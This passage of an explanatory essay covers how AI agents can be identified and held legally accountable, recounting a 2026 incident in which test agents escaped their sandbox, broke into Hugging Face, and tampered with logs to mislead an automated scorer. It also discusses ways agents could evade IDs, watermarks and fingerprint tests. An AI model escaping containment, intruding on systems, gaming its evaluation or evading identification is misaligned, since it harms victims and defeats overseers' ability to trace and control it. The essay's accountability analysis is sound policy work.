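If the order covers only the instance, the company has to close just one program. Chan and colleagues define an instance as roughly one user's chat session, and under their definition even asking the model to redo an answer creates a new instance. That definition is precise enough for labelling, but it would make a ban very easy to escape, because the company could start a replacement within seconds and give it 417's memory.

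How much this matters depends on why 417 lied. If a hacker planted false instructions in its conversation, the other 999 may be harmless and banning 417 may be enough. If the cause is in the weights, the ban achieves almost nothing. If each instance talks to 100 customers a day and the model lies in one conversation out of 100,000, the company's 1,000 agents lie once a day on average. Without 417, they would lie 0.999 times a day.

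An order against the weights would stop all 1,000 instances. It would also stop every other business from using the same model, including those whose agents have never lied to anyone. The developer could retrain the model slightly and argue that the new file is not the banned one, so the court would have to decide how much change makes a different model.

An order against the operator avoids these problems. The court could forbid the company to sell insurance through AI agents, however many instances it starts and whichever model it uses. But the order would no longer cover the agents if the company sold them, with their memories, to another firm, and it would not help if nobody could find the operator.

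So who counts as the offender depends on the court's purpose. To award compensation, the court needs to identify the company, but to deter future lies it needs to identify whatever carries the goal that led to this one, which might be one instance or all 1,000. Arbel and colleagues would leave the agents to settle this themselves. They propose a company owned by humans and run by AI agents. The company's acts would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. The agents in charge would have a reason to share the certificate only with agents that had the same goals, since any others might waste the company's money. A court could then fine the company without counting the agents inside it. This might work well for agents that want to trade lawfully, but an agent that is hiding would not want a certificate.

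### Labels for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would show whether an AI agent was involved in an interaction, and which one. They could link the agent's actions to its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. Later that year, Chan and colleagues described what an ID for a single instance might contain. It would have a unique string of characters and could include test results and past incidents, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history. It could also include the ID of any instance that created this one. If an agent created a separate helper for each target of an influence campaign, an investigator who caught one helper could then trace it back to the original agent.

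A business that receives an ID has to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the named issuer really issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Chan and colleagues think existing encryption, digital signatures and standards for labelling content could deal with all three. The business also has to trust the issuer, and a signature can't guarantee that the issuer is trustworthy. A company that hosts an agent can issue the ID and has a reputation to protect. But if someone runs an open-weight model at home, they may be the only person able to describe the agent accurately, and they may want to hide it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could be stolen.

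An agent could also decline to present an ID. Chan and colleagues recommended that services should still admit agents without one, though a bank might limit how often they could make transactions. That was sensible for an experiment, but an agent with something to hide would accept slower service. If services turned unlabelled agents away, it could pretend to be a person or an ordinary program. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* observes that ordinary programs have no IDs and that giving them all one could be infeasible. Labelling honest agents will therefore expose a dishonest one only if people and ordinary programs also have to prove what they are.

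In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would be effective or practical at scale. The technology has since matured, but Blycha and colleagues found in late 2026 that current protocols could establish only that an agent existed and had technical permission to act. A registry would also have to establish who was legally responsible for the agent, which these protocols could not do.

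### Asking people to prove they are human

Websites try to keep out software with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that better AI might make CAPTCHAs useless. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) discusses digital proof, designed to protect privacy, that someone online is a real person. A person might prove to an issuer once that they are human, then show websites the credential without giving a name.

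If each person can get only one credential, then 1,000 false identities require 1,000 people. This makes false identities somewhat harder to multiply than software, which is easy to copy. But the credential proves only that a human obtained it, and that human may since have handed it to an AI agent.

Suppose a credential would let an AI agent earn an extra $50 a month, and the person who holds it would sell it for $10. Both would gain from a sale at any price in between. Leibo and colleagues fear a market in which poor people sell their identities to AI systems, mainly so that the buyers can evade sanctions. They suggest making credentials non-transferable. A face scan at every login would stop a buyer from using the credential alone, but the buyer could still pay the seller to perform each scan.

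Preventing credential rental conflicts with anonymity. Someone could detect a rented credential by noticing that it had been used to open accounts on 300 websites in a week, but the same records would show which websites an honest person uses. If the design hides those records from everyone, it also protects the renter. Websites can partly address this by each allowing only one account per credential, which they can enforce without knowing what the holder does elsewhere. An agent with a single rented credential could still open an account on each of the 300 websites, but no more than one on any of them.

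Any such scheme would also most burden people with good reasons to avoid identification, such as whistleblowers, and those who lack the documents an issuer might ask for. Agent IDs can expose people too, because an agent's records reveal what its user has been doing. Chan and colleagues suggest that in some cases only government authorities should see the user's identity, but accept that anyone who obtains it could leak it, deliberately or not.

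Identity checks are easier to justify where a false identity does serious damage. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people. A legislature could likewise require proof of personhood to open a bank account but not to read a newspaper or post on a forum, though hidden agents could then still post on the forum.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

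A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's text or images so that someone with the right detector can tell an AI produced them. Chan and colleagues note that watermarks normally carry no information about the particular system, although they could carry an ID. Leibo and colleagues propose that the companies that supply models add a separate watermark for each agent.

Recognising an AI by its watermark depends on the supplier's cooperation. Someone who runs an open-weight model can often leave the watermark out, and another program can remove it by rewording the text. Watermarks are also poorly suited to identifying an AI behind a break-in, because an intruding agent mostly leaves short commands, which have little room for a pattern.

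A fingerprint identifies the model itself. Investigators who have seized a model's weights can calculate a short code from the file and compare it with the codes of known models. Changing a single weight changes the code, though comparing the files directly might still show that they are nearly identical. Without the file, investigators could ask the agent a set of questions and compare its answers with those of known models. This gives only the probability of a match, and an agent that recognised the test might answer differently.

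| Method | Is an AI acting? | Which AI is it? | Who runs it? | How an agent might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Sometimes | No | No | Solve it, or pay a person to |
| Personhood credential | Shows only that a human obtained it | No | No | Rent or buy one |
| Agent ID | Yes, if the agent presents it | Yes | Only if the ID includes this | Present none, or steal one |
| Watermark | Yes, for marked output | Only if it carries an ID | Only if it carries an ID | Use a model without one |
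| Fingerprint of weights | Shows that a model was present | The model, but not the instance | No | Alter the weights |
| User account | No | No | Names the account holder | Use someone else's account |

### Tracing the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how investigators traced unknown agents in practice. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a later technical report by OpenAI supply most of the dates:

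- **9 to 13 July:** The agents carried out about 17,600 recorded actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which it had detected earlier that week. It knew that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model or whose.
- **17 July:** OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its own data.
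- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used.
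- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face established within days that it was dealing with AI. It had more difficulty identifying the model, and thought the attacker was using either a public service with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model OpenAI had never released, so a library of fingerprints taken from public models could not have matched it.

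Identifying who ran the agents took a week from the end of the attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the match by comparing ordinary records, not through an agent ID or a watermark. Hugging Face had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It had switched to an open-weight model after commercial models blocked the work because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without that analysis.

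Some of the evidence led to the wrong people, because the agents had used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and had launched part of the attack from an application run by a customer of another technology company, Modal Labs. A sanction based only on account names would therefore have punished victims. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Hugging Face later amended its description of the attack to make clear that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure.

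OpenAI could have recognised its own agents sooner. On 27 June its staff had traced suspicious internal activity to the same kind of test, but the responders on call advised there was no need to stop it. The company has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Identifying which instances took part required much more access. OpenAI gave two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the groups identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, of which 700 joined the attack. Penalising every agent that exchanged messages would therefore have punished about 500 that did not join. Credentials could not always distinguish participants from the others, because OpenAI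 had given many agents the same credentials for an internal service.

The agents had also tampered with logs of their own actions, mainly to mislead the test's automatic scorer. An agent trying to mislead investigators could do the same, so an operator needs to keep these logs where its agents cannot edit them.

Like the court in the insurance example, OpenAI had to choose what to ban, and for the research model it chose the weights. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of models and locked the weights away. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another saved version it had since identified, so finding them all took nine days, even though OpenAI owned the systems and had full access to them.

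GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, but OpenAI released it to the public the same month. The company argues that its products have protections the test lacked. It reports that adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. This is the company's own measurement, but it suggests that a ban on weights may be too broad when the danger depends on how someone runs them.

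### Twelve weeks in Australia

Hugging Face discovered and publicly reported the intrusion, so OpenAI could compare the report with its own records. Tracing an intruder can take much longer when the victim does not know about the intrusion. In another 2026 case, an AI agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government was not told until 10 September. Australian government websites also feature in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK, though no court has yet tested the allegations.

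The two Medicare dates are 84 days apart, but they do not show how much of that time passed before anyone noticed the access and how much passed before someone decided to tell the government. Better identification would shorten only the delay in noticing. The delay in telling the government calls for a duty to report, with a deadline that starts when the operator learns what its agent has done.

### When the culprit decides the response

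In RAND's exercise about a global cyberattack, Smith and colleagues did not at first tell participants who was responsible. Participants learned that an attack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and they had to recommend a response before anyone knew that AI agents had acted on their own.

The participants' recommendations depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to deter further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists had, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent had, they would want to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could have caused a war and left the agent free to spread.

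Participants wanted a quick way to find an agent's origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. These would give investigators more time and carry less risk than retaliating against a suspect.

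The exercise supplied the answer after a week of game time, about as long as it took to trace the real attack on Hugging Face. But four discussions of an invented crisis are weak evidence of how quickly a government could find the answer on its own. In the real case, OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and stored files, and when it found Hugging Face's credentials among the files, it contacted the company.

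If an ownerless agent ran on hacked computers, no company could make that match. Investigators who seized a copy might identify its model from the weights, and its instructions or memory might lead them to whoever started it. If that person was dead or had left no trace, investigators could still compare memories and digital keys to confirm that other copies belonged to the same agent, but they would have nobody to order to remove those copies.

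## Who answers for an AI's acts, and what if it has no owner?

Investigators traced the agents that attacked Hugging Face to OpenAI, a company with a known address and money to pay damages. California is now testing in court how far such a company must answer for what its agents do.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the attack as OpenAI's own act. It alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

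The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which is meant to stop unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while breaking its own internal policies. According to Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*, the complaint says that OpenAI checked in real time the written reasoning of models its employees used, but not that of agents in training.

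The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. American courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint they knew was hazardous, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid painkillers.

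Neither claim requires California to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors using the federal hacking statute would generally have to show intent, which is difficult when no employee chose the target. California only has to show what the company knew and did before the agents got out. The complaint lists warnings, including an agent that OpenAI's staff noticed on the internet on 26 May and a failure of a shared service on 4 July. Clubic reports the allegation that tests resumed on 7 July without closer monitoring.

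The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI may have regained control without difficulty in some of them. It had made only 27 such incidents public, according to Clubic.

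Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained through unfair competition and give up any resulting profits. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both companies, the penalty would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each customer a business misled, and a million misled users would make the penalty $2.5 billion for each company.

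OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its agents did. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that he also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled Bonta's investigators and said the company had found no other incident as severe. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted documents. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit could force a fuller account of what happened even if it achieved nothing else. A settlement before trial might prevent that.

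*California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. No court had ruled on them by then. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry.

### The defence that the AI acted alone

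OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That may be accurate, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, six months before the attack, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

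Legislators were acting early, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the defence had worked. It cited a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

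The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained, according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). Under the final text, a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault.

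Suppose a shop's AI agent deletes a supplier's database. Under AB 316, the shop cannot plead that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable shopkeeper would have expected the deletion and that the developer trained the model badly. The developer can reply that the shop gave the agent too much access. If a court finds that each took reasonable care, the supplier may recover nothing in negligence. AB 316 therefore leaves most of the responsibility gap open, because defendants can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, which is close to the defence it bars. Strict liability would protect the supplier better, because the supplier would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

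This is why the word "foreseeable" matters so much in California's complaint. AB 316 also may not apply to that case, because the statute refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the plaintiff is the People of California, not Hugging Face. The state could answer that a public nuisance harms the public it represents.

### When the owner is gone

AB 316 is useful only if there is a defendant. Leibo and colleagues imagine a self-funding agent that causes harm years after its owner's death, and in that case there might be none. If programmers around the world contributed to the agent's open-source code, a victim might be unable to trace the fault to any of them. The developer of the underlying model might be known, but could argue that it could not have foreseen what a stranger would build or what the agent would do years later.

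Few such agents would be legally ownerless, but their new owners might have neither a duty to compensate a victim nor the means to do so. A dead person's property passes to their heirs, or to the state if there are none, and in Britain the Crown takes the property of a dissolved company. An heir might not know that she had inherited a program, in which case she would not have been careless, and she might have spent the rest of the estate before the harm occurred. The Crown can disclaim property it does not want, which would probably include an agent with lawsuits against it.

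### A company with no members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern described how software might acquire a company under existing American law. He used the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and can write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. The procedure has four steps:

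1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever the software decides.
3. She transfers the software, its hardware and some money to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The company is still a legal person, and its operating agreement gives the software's decisions legal effect. The software remains an object, so an exclusion statute would not prevent the arrangement. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers might.

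The last step is the weakest, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement could override this rule, but a court might well refuse to read the law that way. Two LLCs that owned each other might avoid the problem, since each would have a member even though no human owned either. Dissolution might not stop the software, because somebody has to close a dissolved company's accounts and pay its debts, and an LLC without members would have nobody to do it.

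A victim could be better off dealing with a company like this than with an agent that has no legal form, because the company has a name, a registered address for legal papers and perhaps a bank balance. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki nevertheless considers such companies a serious threat. LoPucki expects them to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over businesses run by people, who can go to prison. The software could also trade under the company's identity without revealing that no human was in charge.

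LoPucki doubts that governments could police these companies. Software could control most types of company in most countries, not only American LLCs. A company could avoid one state's rules by moving its registration to another, and states compete for registration fees, which discourages them from being strict. American states also do not know who controls the companies they register, so they cannot identify those that no person controls. Congress tried to address this in 2021 by requiring most companies to report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States.

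Banks are a partial check, because American rules require them to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it. But the software could pay someone to be that person. *Mal-Who?* (Schnader, 2019) proposes that the law require human control of any AI company without human members, and a paid nominee could defeat that rule too. The nominee would at least give the victim a human to sue, although that person probably couldn't pay much in damages.

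### Legal papers through a chat box

American courts have already dealt with a company, bZeroX, whose founders tried to hand control of its business to a large group of people. The company ran software for trading digital assets with borrowed money. In August 2021 it transferred control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members hold digital tokens and vote on how to run the software. The organisation later took the name Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, alleged that the founders hoped the transfer would put the business beyond the reach of the law.

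The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022 for illegal trading and failing to register. A DAO has no office to deliver papers to, so the regulator submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The judge accepted this, partly because people on the forum were soon discussing the lawsuit. After industry groups objected, he also had the CFTC serve the two founders, who held tokens.

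He then found that the DAO was an unincorporated association, the category California law uses for clubs and other informal groups, and could be sued as one. Nobody appeared to defend it. In June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down. The shutdown order also covered the site's hosting companies, which could obey it even if no token holder did.

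Service through the chat box worked in the Ooki case because people were reading the messages. If an ownerless AI agent runs a website, the agent might be the only reader. Legal notice is meant to give anyone who stands to lose something a chance to defend it, and it is doubtful that notifying a program does this. A court could still accept such service as the best available, together with a public notice addressed to anyone who claims to own the agent. The court's treatment of Ooki as an association would be harder to apply, because an association needs members and an ownerless agent has none.

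### Code that nobody can own

Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, had even less of an owner. It mixes users' coins so that outsiders cannot see who paid whom. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued the Treasury over the sanctions.

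Much of Tornado Cash consists of smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the computers of the Ethereum network. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change some of these programs, and nobody has been able to alter or remove them since. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning them. The sanctions statute lets the government block foreigners' property. The court reasoned that these programs were not property, because property is something a person can own and keep others from using, and no one can keep others from using them. It acknowledged that the statute was older than the technology but left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

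Most ownerless AI agents would not escape the law in the same way, because an agent runs on particular computers, and whoever controls a computer can stop the program and lock others out. The reasoning in *Van Loon* applies better to published weights, since nobody can recall them. Among agents, it would apply best to one running on a network like Ethereum, but current models are much too large to run there. *Van Loon* also interprets only one sanctions statute, and Congress could write a different definition for AI agents.

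Prosecutors pursued the developers of Tornado Cash. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It held him responsible because the software, though it ran automatically, worked as he and his colleagues had designed it. In New York, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to break sanctions. Both men contested their convictions. A third developer, Roman Semenov, faced American charges but was not in custody when Storm stood trial.

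So a developer can remain responsible for software after giving up control of it. The Dutch reasoning would be harder to apply to the maker of an AI agent, because smart contracts do exactly what their code specifies, whereas an agent may do something its maker neither designed nor expected. No prosecution of this kind is possible if the maker is dead or unknown.

### Suing the agent as if it were a ship

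Maritime law has long dealt with valuable moving property whose owner is out of reach. Leibo and colleagues describe a shipowner who may live abroad or hide behind a chain of shell companies in a country that will not cooperate. A sailor with unpaid wages, or the owner of a damaged pier, can instead sue the ship itself through an action in rem.

The claimant asks a court for a warrant, and an officer arrests the ship in port. The owner can free it by providing security for the claim. If no one does so and the claimant wins, the court sells the ship and pays creditors from the proceeds. American courts have used a similar approach to punish wrongdoing. In 1844 the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel* because its captain had attacked other vessels, even though its owners were innocent.

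Leibo and colleagues would let courts treat an ownerless agent like a ship, by seizing its operating funds or "arresting" its core software. They present this as a form of legal personhood, since American maritime law treats the ship as the wrongdoer. English judges see the action more as a way to make the owner appear. The difference matters politically but has little effect on a creditor, because courts in both countries can sell the ship if nobody appears. A legislature that had passed an exclusion statute could still allow actions in rem, because the procedure also works against objects.

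A 1999 American law on internet addresses allows something close to this. If someone registers an address that abuses a trademark and the trademark's owner cannot find them, the owner can sue the address itself, in the district where either the company through which it was registered or the company that keeps the register is based. The court can cancel the address or transfer it to the trademark's owner, but cannot award damages.

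The location of the registrar or registry makes this workable. An action in rem normally requires the thing to be within the court's reach, and Schnader asks where an AI that exists only on networks would be. It might be where most of its servers are, where its data is, or in the country of its creators. He proposes universal jurisdiction, under which any state could act against a malicious AI system with no traceable link to a person or country, much as any state may act against pirates. This would give every court the authority to order a seizure, but a court would still need something in its own country to seize, or another country's help.

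### What a court could seize

Suppose an ownerless agent that sells translations online mistranslates a safety manual, costing a factory $100,000. The agent has $30,000 in a bank, $5,000 of prepaid server time and a web address worth $2,000. Even if the court could sell everything at full value, the factory would get at most $37,000, minus the cost of the case. A human owner who was personally liable would have to pay the rest from other property.

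| Asset | Who would carry out the order | Value to the victim | How the order might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | The bank | Cash | The account is in someone else's name |
| Cryptocurrency | An exchange, or an issuer that can freeze its coins | Cash | The agent alone holds the key needed to move it |
| Rented server | The hosting company | Perhaps a refund of unused rent | Another copy runs elsewhere |
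| Hardware the agent paid for | A court officer | Resale price | Nobody knows where it is |
| Weights | Whoever stores the file | None if the model is public | Other people have the same file |
| Entry in a register | The registrar | The price of the business, if it has a buyer | The agent trades without registration |

The victim usually wants the money, but stopping the agent may require control of the server. A court would have to time its orders carefully. If the hosting company shut the server down first, any cryptocurrency whose key was stored only there might be lost for good. If the bank froze the account first, a capable agent might notice and move its other funds. The court could address both problems by issuing secret orders that take effect simultaneously, then holding a hearing at which anyone could claim the property.

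Seizing the register entry would also let a court sell the agent while it was still running, as courts sell ships. The buyer would become its owner, so a person or company would again be responsible for it, and customers who relied on it would keep the service. The buyer would have to be able to control the agent, or the sale would only provide someone to blame for any further harm. Few people might want an agent that had just cost a factory $100,000. If it didn't sell, the court could order it stopped.

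A ship is much easier to seize than a program because there is only one of it and it has to enter a port to earn money. An agent can move its savings in seconds or leave a copy on another server. An action in rem suits an abandoned business that still has customers and a bank account. A victim who brought one against a fugitive agent running on hacked computers would win a judgment but collect no money.

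### Money set aside in advance

A legislature could require money for compensation to be in place before anything goes wrong, as international law does for oil tankers. Under a 1992 convention, a ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance or other financial security, and a certificate to prove it. Member states must check that tankers using their ports are covered. Victims of a spill can claim directly from the insurer, even if the shipowner is a shell company.

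A register of AI agents could work the same way. An owner would deposit money or buy insurance before the agent received its credential, and businesses would turn away agents without a credential. The translation agent's insurer could then have paid the factory in full. The victim would have a source of money and the agent would not become a legal person, as Chesterman prefers.

Insurance lasts only while someone pays the premiums. An agent with its own income might keep paying them after its owner's death, and the insurer might never learn of the death. The policy could require a named human to confirm each year that they are still responsible for the agent. If nobody answered, the insurer would warn the registrar, and the agent would lose its credential once the cover ended. A deposit avoids missed premiums but ties up money. A bank could easily set aside $100,000 for its trading agent,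 but a student could not do the same, so the amount would have to depend on what each agent could do.

Some agents would stay outside the system, as some drivers do. British motor insurers pay into a fund run by the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. Insurers of registered AI agents, or the companies that supply models and servers, could finance a similar fund for victims of untraceable agents. If a million registered agents each paid $10 a year, the fund could pay 100 claims a year the size of the factory's. Law-abiding owners might resent paying for harm done by untraceable agents, as British drivers indirectly pay for harm done by uninsured drivers. The levy would be easier to justify if it fell on suppliers, who could reduce it by checking whom they serve.

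No such fund could cover the disasters that supporters of prohibition fear. Insurers limit their payouts, and the tanker convention caps a shipowner's liability in most cases. A cyberattack that closed hospitals across a continent could cost more than all the deposits in the register.
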